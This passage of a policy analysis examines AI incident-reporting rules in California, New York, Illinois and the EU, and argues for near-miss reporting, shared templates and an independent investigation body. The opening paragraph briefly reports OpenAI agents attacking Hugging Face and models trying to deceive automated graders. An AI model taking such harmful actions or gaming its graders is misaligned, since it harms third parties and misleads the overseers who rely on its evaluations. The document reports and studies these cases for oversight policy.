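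OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). Only the law's deception category could still apply. OpenAI has reported that models sometimes tried to alter their outputs to deceive automated graders, but lawyers could argue about whether this got around the company's controls and whether it showed a materially higher risk. The attack fits more easily under the EU's Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

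New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version had tied incidents to much larger harms, such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. When the governor signed the law, her office said the 72 hours begin once the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, the 72 hours never begin if a developer stays undecided about whether an ambiguous event was an incident.

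Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo audits. An audit could reveal what a reporting rule misses, though it doesn't make anyone find the cause of an incident. For example, an auditor could randomly sample events that a developer chose not to report and check whether the evidence supported that choice. An auditor who only confirmed that the developer had a written incident procedure would learn almost nothing about the unexplained cases.

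### What a harm-based definition leaves out

Article 73 requires reports only after serious harm has occurred, although the Commission's draft guidance describes it as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. Most of SB 53's categories have the same limit.

Suppose a failure mode leads to serious harm once in every 1,000 times it occurs. Even if providers recognise and report every serious harm, an authority that has received no reports can conclude from the rule of three, at 95% confidence, only that the failure mode has occurred no more than about 3,000 times. If providers also had to report near misses, the authority would probably learn of the failure mode long before it caused serious harm.

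Sidhu and colleagues cite Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who have argued for mandatory reporting of near misses as well as incidents. The main objection is that developers would have to write many more reports and officials would have to read them. Similarly, according to the draft guidance, authorities would receive many reports that need no action if breaches of fundamental rights were reported without a filter.

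A developer could answer much of this objection by reporting near misses as totals and writing full reports only for serious cases. The Code of Practice already partly covers this, since it requires information on patterns in monitoring data that may be connected to a serious incident, and gives near misses as an example. But the developer has to provide this information only after a serious incident, which is too late for an early warning.

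### Shared reporting templates

Different forms collect different information about causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definite root cause to the final report. The OECD's framework separates direct causes from contributing factors and offers categories such as human error and misuse. An analyst who combined the two sets of reports would have trouble telling which cases were truly unexplained.

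Sidhu and colleagues propose a shared template that includes "unknown" as an option for suspected contributing factors. Reporters also mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, and a common ID links the first report to any later ones. The template would make it easier for reporters to admit that they don't know the cause, and less tempting to invent one.

The template's single "unknown" box doesn't distinguish an incident with no logs from one that remains unexplained despite complete logs. The codes for medical devices avoid this by recording an investigation's findings separately from its conclusion. The template also has no field for exposure, so an authority couldn't tell whether the reported failures came from 1,000 runs or a billion. It provides for initial, follow-up and final reports, but has no report type for a reopened case.

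Privacy is harder to deal with. Investigators want detailed logs, but the logs may contain users' conversations, and researchers have shown that people can sometimes recover personal information from anonymised data. Removing more detail protects users better but leaves more incidents unexplained. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest that the report contain limited information and that the developer keep more sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, for investigators who request it. This works only if the developer keeps the material long enough for someone to ask for it.

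### Independent investigation

Under all these rules, the developer does most of the investigating, and it may lose money or face lawsuits if it finds a fault in its own system. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures independently.

A case from computer security shows what such a body could add. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. That September, Microsoft published an account of how the key had probably leaked, involving data saved when a computer crashed. In November it acknowledged to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel partly modelled on the NTSB, that the account was inaccurate. It didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. According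 to the board's report, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. Without outside questions, people would probably have kept believing that the theft had been explained.

The board had no power to compel companies to provide evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI investigation body would need that power, along with access to model weights and training data, since outside investigators often can't identify a cause from outputs alone. It would also need expensive specialists whom AI companies are competing to hire.

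Developers could reasonably object that wider access puts trade secrets at risk and that a public report might teach attackers how to exploit a flaw. They may also fear that admitting they don't know the cause will be used against them in court. US law partly addresses this problem in aviation by barring the NTSB's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would make it safer for developers to report a cause as undetermined, but victims would then have to prove their cases without the best available investigation.
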